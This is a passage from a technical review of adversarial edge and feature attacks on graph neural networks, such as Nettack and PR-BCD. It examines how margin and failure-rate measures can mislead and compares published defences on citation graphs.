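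| Still correct (%) | 54.8 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The first edit therefore fooled the GCN on about 45% of the targets. Other experiments with one edit gave lower rates, such as the 33.5% that Ngo and colleagues measured on a retrained GCN. Their targets deliberately included the highest-degree nodes, which partly explains the difference.

One edit can do more damage than it does in any of these results. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) trained a GCN on Cora, kept its weights fixed, and tried every possible change to a single edge of each target node. Adding one edge was enough to change the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes, while deleting one was enough for 14.3%. Allowing either kind of edit also gave 79.6%, so deletion added no successes. The prediction changed after one added edge even for a node with 12 neighbours, all of its own class.

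The result for deletions is close to the one in eight that Dai and colleagues found in 2018, but the result for additions is far above the 29.6% that Nettack achieved against a fixed GCN in the 2026 benchmark. The choice of targets probably explains part of this gap. Nettack is also at a disadvantage compared with an exhaustive search because it ranks edges by their effect on the surrogate and rejects any that fail the degree test.

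### Newer attacks on edges

In *GOttack*, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) try to speed up the search by considering fewer nodes. They describe each node by its positions in small patterns of up to five connected nodes. One group mostly occupies positions at the outer ends of these patterns, far from the opposite end. This group makes up 24% of the nodes in Cora but received 77% of Nettack's first edits. On PolBlogs, it makes up 9% of the nodes but received 97.5% of the first edits. GOttack considers only nodes from this group and ranks them with the same surrogate loss as Nettack.

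This saves some time. GOttack took 48 seconds to attack the targets on Cora, and Nettack took 60. On BlogCatalog, a larger social network, they took 512 and 917 seconds. The gain in strength is less clear. With one edit on Cora, GOttack fooled a retrained GCN on 42% of the targets and Nettack on 34%. Alom and colleagues give overall rates of 52% and 47% for one edit, but these are medians across 15 combinations of graph and network. The means are 45.9% and 44.8%, so on average the two attacks are about equally strong.

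The ranking of attacks also depends heavily on the experiment. Alom and colleagues found that Nettack was the best attack in only three of 65 comparisons, across budgets of one to five edits. In the 2026 benchmark, which shares four authors with the GOttack paper, Nettack was the best in 36 of 48 comparisons with two to five edits on homophilous graphs. But it did badly on two heterophilous graphs, where one edit fooled a fixed GCN on only 2% and 3% of the targets, while a simple gradient attack fooled it on 62% in both graphs.

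#### Graphs with millions of nodes

In 2021, Geisler and colleagues extended attacks on single nodes to a citation graph of 111 million papers. The graph's adjacency matrix would take up 49 petabytes if stored as a full table. Their attack, PR-BCD, avoids storing it by working with a random sample of possible edge edits at a time. It gives each edit in the sample a probability, adjusts the probabilities using gradients, keeps the promising edits and replaces the others with new random ones. At the end, it draws a set of edits that fits the budget.

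Unlike Nettack, PR-BCD uses gradients of the network under attack, so the attacker must know that network's weights. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack against every network tested and at every budget. Geisler and colleagues attribute this to Nettack's linear surrogate. Nettack's scores are exact only for the surrogate, so approximate gradients of the real network can be more useful.

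"Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale" left Nettack out of its tests on the largest graphs because Nettack didn't scale well enough. The paper's own attack, PR-BCD, ran on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, it fooled PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, on around 90% of the targets in a graph of 111 million papers. The same relative budget was enough to fool a fixed GCN on 92% of the targets in a graph of 169,000 papers, but only 38% in Cora-ML. The small graphs in most Nettack experiments may therefore make undefended networks look safer than they would be on graphs of a realistic size.

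### Why are some recent success rates so low?

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, reported much lower success rates for Nettack. They compared it with their own attack, SepAttack, on a two-layer GCN, again with 40 correctly classified targets in each of five runs. The table shows the percentage of Cora targets that the GCN misclassified after direct attacks.

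| Edits per target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 13.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| Nettack | 8.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 19.5 |

The rates are low mainly because both attacks could change only words. The type of GCN and the number of targets are the same as in 2018. The budget is smaller for most targets, but that can't explain the gap, since five edge edits fooled the GCN on more than 96% of the Cora targets in the *DefenseVGAE* test.

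Changing words has less effect than changing edges, which agrees with the 2018 results on the surrogate and with later work. *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding* (2022) allowed up to 100 feature edits per attack because smaller numbers had less effect on GNNs than edge edits. The surrogate's formula suggests this is because a new link brings all the words of another paper into the target's average and reduces the weight of the target's own words, whereas a word edit changes a single entry in one paper.

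With five edits, SepAttack succeeds 46 times out of 200, compared with 39 for Nettack. The difference is larger on CiteSeer, with 39 successes against 21. SepAttack is also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora compared with 352 for Nettack.

Despite their different results, SepAttack and Nettack score word edits the same way in a targeted attack. Both multiply two numbers: the weight of the edited paper in the target's row of Â², and the difference between the word's weights for the strongest wrong class and for the true class. SepAttack saves time by computing the scores once and making the best edits all together.

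The two attacks would therefore choose mostly the same edits if they used the same weights and could change any word. But SepAttack reads the weights of the GCN it attacks, while Nettack has to train a surrogate. Nettack's original design also includes a rule against adding words that look out of place, which SepAttack lacks. Either difference could explain the additional successes, and Mafi and colleagues don't test them separately.

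Whether the attacker can change the target itself matters much less for word edits than for edge edits. With five word edits on Cora, Nettack fooled the GCN on 16.5% of the targets by changing only the words of neighbouring papers, compared with 19.5% when it changed the target's own words. The difference is small because a neighbour's words can carry nearly as much weight in the GCN's average as the target's own. With edge edits, an attacker who can't change the target can't link it directly to a node of another class, which is the most harmful kind of edit.

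## What do the margin and the failure rate measure?

Experimenters often summarise a network's resistance to Nettack with two numbers. The average margin describes how far the targets' predictions are from flipping. The failure rate is the share of targets on which the attack fails, meaning that the network still classifies them correctly. A defender wants both numbers to be high, but the network with the higher average margin can have the lower failure rate. Both numbers also depend on details that a table of results may leave out, such as which model was used to select the targets.

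### Definitions

Suppose an experiment has n targets. The prediction for target v comes from the graph edited for v. Let Z(v, c) be the probability that the network gives to class c for this target, and y the target's true class. The classification margin is

m(v) = Z(v, y) − max over c ≠ y of Z(v, c)

The two summary numbers are

average margin M = (1/n) · Σ m(v)

failure rate F = (number of targets with m(v) > 0) / n

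The model classifies a target node correctly if the node's margin is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. The failure rate therefore depends only on the sign of each margin, while the average margin also depends on its size.

Because Z holds probabilities, the margin lies between −1 and 1. A prediction can be correct without being confident. For example, if a network gives a probability of 0.16 to the true topic of a Cora paper and 0.14 to each of the other six topics, its prediction is correct but the margin is only 0.02.

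Zügner and colleagues use this definition for their results, whereas Nettack's surrogate loss uses the raw scores, called logits. The logit margin ℓ is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class, and it has no upper or lower limit. A logit margin of 1 means that the true class is about 2.7 times as probable as its strongest rival. If p is the probability of the true class and q that of the strongest wrong class, the two margins are related by

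m = (p + q) · tanh(ℓ/2)

Tanh keeps the sign of its input and levels off at −1 and 1, so the logit and probability margins always have the same sign and give the same failure rate. Their averages can have opposite signs, however. For example, four targets in a two-class graph with logit margins of 6, −1, −1 and −1 have an average logit margin of 0.75 but an average probability margin of −0.10, because tanh compresses the one large value. An average margin is hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it uses.

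### Other names for the same numbers

The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) lists attack success rate, misclassification rate and classification margin among the measures in use. Most of the names translate easily:

| Name | Equivalent | Defender wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, accuracy on targets, share of correct classifications | F | high |
| Attack success rate, misclassification rate | 1 − F, if both count all targets | low |
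| Classification margin, "confidence different" | m | high |
| Surrogate loss | −ℓ, on the surrogate | low |

*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) uses the odd name "confidence different" and notes that it is equivalent to the classification margin. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) uses "adversarial accuracy" for both targeted and global attacks. The term means the failure rate over separately attacked nodes when the attack is targeted, but the accuracy over many nodes on a single edited graph when it is global, so the two figures aren't comparable.

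Attack success rates may also differ in which targets they count. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018) divides the number of successes by the total number of targets. *Link-Backdoor* (2022), which attacks models that predict missing edges, describes its rate as a share of only the edges that the clean model predicted correctly. It also reports the average confidence of the wrong predictions, but only over successful attacks, so this number can rise even as the attack succeeds less often.

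A different measure is the average number of edits needed to fool the network. "Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding" stops at 20 edits per target and records 20 if the attack hasn't succeeded by then. If the attack succeeds on three targets after two, three and four edits and fails on a fourth, the average is 7.25, whether the fourth would have needed 21 edits or 200.

### How the two can disagree

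Suppose two networks face an attack on five targets each, with these results:

| Network | Margins | Average margin | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, −0.05, −0.05, −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 | −0.10 | 0.8 |

Network A has the better average margin but misclassifies three of the five targets, while B misclassifies only one. A's two correct predictions are very confident, which raises its average, and B's single mistake is confident enough to bring its average below zero.

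Splitting the average into its parts makes the reason clear:

M = F · (average margin of the correct targets) − (1 − F) · (average shortfall of the wrong ones)

For A this gives 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.30, and for B 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10. Probability margins lie between −1 and 1, so the average limits the failure rate, but only loosely. An average of 0.30 means F is at least 0.30, and an average of −0.10 means F is at most 0.90.

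Which network is better depends on the purpose. An operator who acts on every prediction would prefer B, because it makes fewer mistakes. If the attacker could make another edit or two, B's four narrowly correct predictions might become errors, while A's two correct predictions would probably be safer. The failure rate doesn't show this risk, because it counts a correct prediction the same whether its margin is 0.01 or 0.9.

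Such a reversal also occurred in an experiment in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020). One defended GCN had a lower average margin than the undefended GCN but a higher failure rate, although both differences were within the sampling error.

### More loss, but few new errors

An attack can also lower the margins a great deal while causing few additional errors. Ma, Ding and Mei found this with a global evasion attack that changes features, in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020). The attacker knows the graph but not the network's weights or predictions, and may alter only 1% of the nodes and none of the best-connected ones. Every chosen node receives the same small change to its features, so the attacker mainly has to decide which nodes to change.

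Ma and colleagues first ranked the nodes by how often short random walks through the graph end at them. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this score is proportional to the expected rise in loss from altering the node. The loss in their proof is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, summed over all nodes. This equals the negative of the average logit margin, multiplied by the number of nodes.

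They then attacked a GCN on Citeseer with increasingly large feature changes and measured the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The loss rose almost linearly, but accuracy soon stopped falling. At the strength used for their main comparison, the attack lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 69.9%, and altering randomly chosen nodes lowered it nearly as much, to 71.3%. When they barred the attack from altering the best-connected 30% of nodes instead of the top 10%, choosing nodes by the ranking lowered accuracy no more than choosing them at random (72.9% against 72.6%).

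Ma and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. After a network misclassifies a node, the loss at that node can keep growing without adding another error. The highest-ranked nodes often influence the same part of the graph, so altering more of them mostly makes existing errors worse. A corrected version of the attack skips the neighbours of nodes already chosen and ignores nodes that earlier choices have probably caused the network to misclassify. It cut accuracy to 65.1%, or 67.8% under the stricter limit. In the test with increasingly large changes, it lowered accuracy more than any other method once the changes were large, but raised the loss the least.

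In their 2021 paper on large graphs, Geisler and colleagues describe a related problem with edge edits. A global attacker who maximises the average cross-entropy can use much of a small budget on nodes that are already misclassified, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of a node's true class from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles its loss, from 4.6 to 9.2, but changes its probability margin by at most 0.02. When Geisler and colleagues switched to a loss that ignores misclassified nodes, a greedy gradient attack became more than 200% stronger.

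Nettack has a separate budget for each target, so extra edits on one target don't leave fewer for another. But it keeps editing after the surrogate's prediction has flipped, so a larger budget can lower the average margin without changing the failure rate.

### The margin depends on confidence

Suppose a network gives a target the logits 2, 1 and 0, with the true class first. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the margin is 0.42. A second network gives the same target logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Its probabilities are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, so its margin is 0.035. Both networks rank the classes in the same order, so they make the same prediction.

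Suppose one network's logits are always a tenth of another's. The two networks will predict the same class for every node of every edited graph, so they are equally robust and have the same failure rate. Their average probability margins may still be very different. Using logit margins doesn't solve the problem, because those differ by a factor of ten.

Low confidence can even make a weak network look better. Suppose that both networks face five targets, again with logits of 2, 1 and 0 in the first network and a tenth of that in the second. In both, the true class has the highest logit for one target and the second highest for the other four. The failure rate is 0.2 for both. The average margin is −0.25 for the first network but −0.02 for the second, which makes the attacker and defender look almost evenly matched. In general, shrinking all the logits far enough moves the average margin towards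 zero, which makes a network that loses most of its targets look better and one that keeps most of them look worse.

The size of the logits depends on the architecture and on training choices, such as how long training lasts and how strongly it discourages large weights. Defences often change some of these, so a gap in average margin between a defended and an undefended network may partly reflect a difference in confidence. In the 2020 experiment by Geisler and colleagues, one defended network misclassified about two thirds of the targets on Cora-ML and still had an average margin of 0.00. Either nearly uniform probabilities or a few confident correct predictions that offset a larger number of narrow errors would produce this result, and the average margin and failure rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

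The margin also depends on the number of classes. If the two largest logits are 2 and 1 and any others are 0, the margin is 0.46 with two classes, 0.42 with three and 0.31 with seven. Average margins from graphs with different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same type of network.

The failure rate is the safer measure for comparing different architectures. The margin is more useful for following one trained network as the attacker's budget grows, because it can show a decline before any prediction flips. Dividing each network's logits by a constant makes margins fairer to compare across networks and changes no predictions. The constant is chosen so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on clean validation nodes, but the two may not match on the edited graphs.

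### How many targets were correct before the attack?

A failure rate below 1 isn't entirely due to the attack if the network already misclassified some targets beforehand. This can happen when a different model selects the targets, as in the 2018 experiments, where the GCN correctly classified 90% of the targets on Cora-ML before the attack. That share, the clean baseline, is the figure to compare with the result after the attack.

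Suppose the surrogate selects 100 targets and a defended network produces these results:

| | Correct after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 55 | 25 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 |

The clean baseline is 0.80 and the failure rate is 0.60. The table gives three possible "success rates" for the attacker. The network misclassifies 40% of all targets after the attack. The attack caused an error on 25% of all targets, or 31% of those that were correct before. It also accidentally corrected five predictions, so subtracting the failure rate from the baseline doesn't give the number of new errors.

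Accuracy before the attack can change how two networks compare. Suppose an undefended network classifies 95 of the same targets correctly before the attack and 58 afterwards. The failure rates of 0.58 and 0.60 are almost equal, but the undefended network lost a net 37 correct predictions and the defended one lost 20. The defence reduced the damage from the attack, but its lower accuracy on the clean graph offset nearly all of that gain. An operator who expects every node to be attacked would see little difference between the two networks, while one who expects few attacks would choose the undefended network.

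Counting only targets that were correct before the attack excludes the initial errors, but it lets a poor classifier get a perfect score. A network that assigns every paper to the same topic never changes its prediction, so it keeps all of its initially correct targets and scores 1. The problem shows only in its poor accuracy on the clean graph.

Ngo and colleagues choose targets that the network under attack already classifies correctly, so every evasion test starts from a baseline of 1. But different networks may then be tested on different targets, and a network that gets only the easy nodes right is tested only on easy nodes. Using only nodes that all the networks classify correctly on the clean graph would give them the same targets and keep the baseline at 1, but it would leave out any node that even one network misclassifies.

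In a poisoning test, none of these rules guarantees a baseline of 1. Training usually starts from random weights, so a network retrained on the clean graph may misclassify a target that the original network classified correctly. To separate this effect from the attack, an experimenter can retrain the network on the clean graph and count the misclassified targets.

Zügner and colleagues retrained each network ten times per attack, so the failure rate can depend on whether misclassifications are counted in each run or from each target's average margin. Suppose a target has a margin of 0.1 in six runs and −0.4 in the other four. The network classifies it correctly in 60% of the runs, but its average margin is −0.1, so a count based on averages would record it as misclassified.

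### How precise is a failure rate?

If the attacks are independent and have the same chance of failing, the standard error of the failure rate is

√( F · (1 − F) / n )

For a failure rate of 0.63 over 120 attacks, the standard error is about 0.044. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either side, from 0.54 to 0.72. For the average margin, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual margins divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 0.5, close to that of network A above, the standard error over 120 attacks is 0.046. Small gaps between networks, such as five percentage points, are therefore weak evidence in a test of this size.

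The attacks are rarely independent, though, because all the targets in a run share the same trained network and labelled nodes. With 40 targets in each of three runs, a correlation of just 0.05 between outcomes within a run would raise the standard error from 0.044 to 0.076. Some nodes may also be targets in more than one run, especially when the protocol selects extreme cases, such as the ten nodes with the highest degree in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark.

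Selecting targets by margin has the opposite effect. Suppose the ten targets with the highest margins in each run always survive, the ten with the lowest margins survive 20% of the time, and the other 20 survive 66% of the time. The overall failure rate is again 0.63, but the standard error is only 0.036, because the numbers of easy and hard targets are fixed in advance. That error applies only to this mixture of targets, and the failure rate among all nodes in the graph could be quite different.

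An experimenter can also estimate the error from the variation between runs, which accounts for the shared network, but a handful of runs gives a very rough estimate. "Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation" uses three random seeds and reports a failure rate of 0.03 ± 0.00 for an undefended GCN on Citeseer. If each run had 40 targets, as in 2018, one surviving target per run would give this result. The runs would agree by chance, and the formula above would still give an error of about 0.014. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval also has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of about two.

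The number after the ± sign means different things in different papers. In the 2020 paper it is the standard error of the mean, whereas Ngo and colleagues report standard deviations, which describe the spread of the individual results. With 15 independent runs, a standard deviation is almost four times the standard error.

Comparisons are more precise when two networks face the same edited graphs, because the experimenter can compare them target by target. Suppose one network survives 76 of 120 attacks and another survives 66. If the two sets of attacks were independent, the difference of 0.083 in survival rate would have a standard error of 0.063 and could easily be due to chance. If the attacks were the same, and only the first network classified 14 of the targets correctly and only the second classified another four correctly, the standard error would be 0.035 and the evidence for a real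 difference would be much stronger. This calculation ignores any correlation between targets, and readers can do it only if the paper publishes the result for each target.

### What a complete report includes

Ngo and colleagues ask for results averaged over several random splits, with standard deviations, and for tests on both defended and undefended networks. To interpret the average margin and the failure rate, a reader also needs to know:

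- both numbers on the clean graph, for the same targets;
- whether the margin uses probabilities or logits;
- which model selected the targets, by what rule, and whether every network faced the same ones;
- how many targets were correct before the attack and wrong after it, and how many went the other way;
- the number of targets, splits and training runs, and how the experimenter combined repeated runs;
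- whether the ± figure is a standard deviation or a standard error;
- ideally, the margin of every target before and after the attack, from which readers can calculate most of the rest.

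## How do defended networks score under Nettack?

In an evasion test on two citation graphs, the best defended network correctly classified 62% and 65% of Nettack's targets, compared with 18% and 3% for an undefended GCN. Some other defences gained far less. Geisler and colleagues published the test in the 2020 paper that presents their own defence. They report both the average margin and the failure rate.

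Nettack typically links the target to a paper on another topic that shares few or no words with the target, and most defences rely on this pattern. A network can limit the damage by deleting these links, giving them less weight, or using an average that a few unusual neighbours can't move far.

### Deleting edges between dissimilar papers

Jaccard-GCN, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, deletes suspicious edges and then runs an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. For each edge, it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two papers' word lists:

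J(u, v) = (number of words in both papers) / (number of words in at least one of them)

Two papers with 20 words each, four of them in common, have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. In Wu and colleagues' example attack on Cora-ML, Nettack deleted one edge with a similarity of 0.113 and added two with a similarity of zero. Their defence deletes every edge with a similarity of zero. Geisler and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01, which is nearly the same rule, because a single shared word keeps an edge unless the two papers have at least 100 distinct words between them.

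Wu and colleagues arrived at this rule by letting training choose the edge weights. They took the Cora-ML paper that a GCN classified most confidently and attacked it with Nettack. After retraining, an ordinary GCN gave a wrong class a probability of 0.998, while a GCN with trainable edge weights gave the correct class 0.912. Most of the edges between dissimilar papers received low weights. This result, from only one target, suggested that deleting those edges before training might work as well, with a single pass over the graph and no extra weights to train.

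The filter can't restore links that Nettack has deleted, and it keeps any fake link between papers that happen to share a word.

### Keeping only the broad structure of the graph

Nettack barely changes the large-scale structure of a graph, as Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues found in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020). Their defence, SVD-GCN, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

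A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are ordered from largest to smallest. Patterns with large values involve many edges, such as those within a big group of papers that cite each other, while patterns with small values hold local detail. SVD-GCN keeps only the first r terms and passes the result to a GCN. It does the same with the feature matrix.

In a direct attack, the edited edges form a star centred on the target. The largest singular value of a star with n edges is √n, so an attack with the usual budget of the target's degree d plus two has a value of √(d + 2), or about 2.2 for a paper with three citations. If the r-th singular value of the graph is larger than this, dropping the smaller terms should remove most of the attack. This argument is approximate because the patterns in the edited graph mix fake and genuine edges. Entezari and colleagues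 tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50, and 10 worked best. They estimate that only about 0.2% of the nodes in Cora-ML have so many edges that this rank would fail to remove an attack on them.

But the target's genuine edges also form a star, whose singular value is √d, slightly smaller than the attack's. The size of the singular value alone therefore can't separate fake edges from genuine ones. The genuine edges probably survive better because they tend to belong to a larger pattern, such as a dense group of papers on one topic. Some are still lost. On the unattacked Cora-ML graph, SVD-GCN classified 76% of the targets correctly, compared with 82% for an ordinary GCN.

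### Giving some neighbours less weight

RGCN comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a different group from the one that studied heterophily. It describes each node with a normal distribution instead of a fixed vector, so each of the node's hidden numbers has a mean and a variance. When RGCN averages over neighbours, it multiplies the mean of neighbour j by

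α_j = exp(−γσ_j)

where σ_j is the neighbour's variance and γ is 1 in their experiments. A variance of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.90, and a variance of 1 gives 0.37. The idea is that attacked nodes will have high variances and therefore affect other nodes less. In poisoning tests with Nettack, the average variance of the targets did rise with the number of edits.

This factor counters Nettack's typical edit only indirectly, because it depends on the neighbour's variance and not on how much the neighbour differs from the target. The harmful neighbour in a direct attack is usually an ordinary paper on another topic, which needn't have a high variance. A high variance at the target reduces the target's effect on other papers, but also reduces the weight of its own words in its own average. In direct attacks on papers with more than ten edges, RGCN stayed more accurate than an undefended GCN, but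 the accuracy of both fell quickly. Zhu and colleagues report results for only the first five edits because the accuracy of every network was too low after that.

GNNGuard compares each neighbour with the target directly. Its designers, Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, measure the cosine similarity s between the vectors of two linked nodes and set the weights in node u's average to

neighbour v: s(u, v) / Σ s · N/(N + 1)  
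node u itself: 1/(N + 1)

where the sum runs over u's neighbours and N is the number of neighbours with a similarity other than zero. Suppose a target has two genuine neighbours with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, and Nettack adds one with a similarity of 0.02. The weights are 0.43, 0.29 and 0.03 for the neighbours and 0.25 for the target itself. With equal weights, the fake neighbour would also have 0.25.

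GNNGuard compares connected nodes in every layer, using their vectors from the previous layer, whereas Jaccard-GCN compares their original words once. It also learns when to cut an edge completely. It mixes each new edge weight with the one from the previous layer so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly between layers. Zhang and Zitnik designed GNNGuard for poisoning attacks, and Geisler and colleagues didn't include it in their test.

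### Replacing the average

Geisler and colleagues leave the edges in place and change how the network combines the neighbours' vectors. Their starting point is the medoid, the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing a single input makes a network hard to train, so they use a smooth version, the Soft Medoid. It is a weighted average in which input i has a weight proportional to

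exp( −(1/T) · total distance from input i to all the inputs )

Inputs far from the rest have almost no weight. The temperature T controls how sharply weight falls with distance. As T approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as T grows, it approaches the ordinary mean.

Suppose a node has three genuine inputs equal to 0 and two inputs from fake edges equal to 10. The mean is 4, but the Soft Medoid with T = 1 is about 0.0003, because each fake input is farther from the rest and so gets only e⁻¹⁰ times the weight of a genuine one. With three fake inputs and two genuine ones, the Soft Medoid is almost exactly 10.

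This tipping point is the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. One input is always enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. The Soft Medoid's tends to 0.5, the highest possible value for an average of this type. If m of n inputs are fake and lie at a distance p from the genuine ones, each fake input has exp(−(n − 2m)p/T) times the weight of a genuine input, where T is the temperature. While genuine inputs are in the majority, this weight shrinks exponentially as p grows, which more than offsets the added distance. Geisler and colleagues prove that the 0.5 limit holds at any finite temperature.

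A breakdown point of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the result can still move a limited distance, and that may be enough to change the class. In the example, fake inputs of 1 instead of 10 would move the Soft Medoid to 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the mean. Nettack's usual budget can also exceed the breakdown point. A target with three citations has four genuine inputs, including itself, and the attacker may add five new links. In a GCN, the limit applies to the total weight of the fake inputs rather than their number. Nettack tends to use low-degree nodes, which carry larger weights, so the limit is easier to reach.

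For this reason, the defence works better when combined with graph diffusion (GDC). Diffusion replaces a paper's citations with weighted links to the papers that random walks from it often reach, and the network uses the 64 links with the largest weights. A paper with three citations then has many more inputs, so a few fake ones are less likely to dominate.

### The 2020 test

Geisler and colleagues chose the edits on a surrogate GCN, trained the other networks on the clean graph and used the edited graph only for prediction. Every network was therefore tested on the same edits, and no defence could score well merely because its gradients are hard for an attacker to use. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, each with 20 labelled papers per class for training and another 20 for validation.

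The paper doesn't list the number of targets or the budget, but it describes the setup as the same as for the evasion attack in the Nettack paper. That would mean 40 targets per seed and a budget of the target's degree plus two, so each score would summarise 120 attacks.

In the table, the numbers after ± are standard errors, and clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the unattacked graph.

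| Graph | Network | Average margin | Failure rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | −0.41 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.06 | 0.823 |
| Cora-ML | GCN with diffusion | −0.48 ± 0.12 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 0.825 |
| Cora-ML | Jaccard-GCN | −0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.777 |
| Cora-ML | RGCN | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.796 |
| Cora-ML | SVD-GCN | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.772 |
| Cora-ML | Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.819 |
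| Cora-ML | Soft Medoid, T = 0.5 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.08 | 0.796 |
| Cora-ML | Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.768 |
| Citeseer | GCN | −0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.712 |
| Citeseer | GCN with diffusion | −0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.703 |
| Citeseer | Jaccard-GCN | −0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.711 |
| Citeseer | RGCN | −0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.719 |
| Citeseer | SVD-GCN | 0.00 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.638 |
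| Citeseer | Soft Medoid, T = 1 | −0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.711 |
| Citeseer | Soft Medoid, T = 0.5 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.709 |
| Citeseer | Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.705 |

All the Soft Medoid networks include diffusion. Diffusion alone has no measurable effect against Nettack, so the gain comes from the Soft Medoid or from combining it with diffusion.

The undefended GCN does better on Cora-ML than in 2018, when it classified only about 1% of the targets correctly. The 2018 figure is for a network retrained after the attack, and attacks without retraining (evasion) tend to succeed less often on this graph.

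#### Which gaps exceed the error?

With three runs per network, the gap between two networks' average scores must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, assuming the runs are independent and vary equally for both networks. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two averages' squared standard errors.

SVD-GCN and the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2 are clearly better than the undefended GCN on both graphs and by both measures. Jaccard-GCN's failure rate is eight percentage points higher than the GCN's on Cora-ML and 14 points higher on Citeseer, but these gaps are only 0.9 and 2.0 times their standard errors, so it is not clearly better. RGCN has a clear advantage on Citeseer. On Cora-ML, its margin is clearly better, but the 17-point gap in failure rate is borderline. RGCN's standard error there is 0.01, which is probably partly luck, since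 120 independent attacks would give about 0.04.

The test doesn't show whether SVD-GCN or the Soft Medoid is better against Nettack. On Cora-ML, the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2 has a higher margin and a lower failure rate than SVD-GCN, but both differences are well within the error. On Citeseer, it leads by 14 points in failure rate and 0.31 in margin, but these differences are also within the error. Every network faced the same edits, so comparing the results target by target might show which is better, but the table gives only averages.

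It also omits how many targets each network classified correctly before the attack. SVD-GCN's clean accuracy is about five points lower than the GCN's on Cora-ML and seven points lower on Citeseer, so it may already have been misclassifying some of the targets.

#### Where the two measures differ

The networks rank in a similar order by margin and by failure rate, and the exceptions are mostly within the error. The two measures differ mainly in the size of the gaps between networks. On Cora-ML, RGCN's failure rate is only nine points above Jaccard-GCN's, but its margin is 0.46 higher.

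This is because RGCN's wrong predictions have margins closer to zero, on average, than Jaccard-GCN's. The average for RGCN's wrong predictions can be no lower than −0.54, the value it would take if every correct prediction had the largest possible margin, 1. For Jaccard-GCN, the same average must be −0.62 or lower. RGCN may have come closer to resisting these attacks, or it may give less extreme probabilities in general.

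Lowering the Soft Medoid's temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.2 raises the failure rate on Citeseer from 0.36 to 0.65 and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. On Cora-ML, the same change raises the failure rate only from 0.54 to 0.62, which is within the error, and lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

### Why did Jaccard-GCN do better in its designers' test?

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN had both done well in their designers' own poisoning tests. The table shows the share of targets classified correctly after Nettack, without and with the defence.

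| Defence | Graph | Designers' test, retrained network | 2020 test, fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Cora-ML | 0.025 → 0.600 | 0.18 → 0.26 |
| Jaccard-GCN | Citeseer | 0.025 → 0.775 | 0.03 → 0.17 |
| SVD-GCN | Cora-ML | 0.01 → 0.59 | 0.18 → 0.64 |
| SVD-GCN | Citeseer | 0.02 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.51 |

SVD-GCN scores about the same in both tests, but Jaccard-GCN does much worse in the second. Wu and colleagues attacked only 40 targets per graph, so their shares have a standard error of up to about 0.08, which is far too small to explain the difference.

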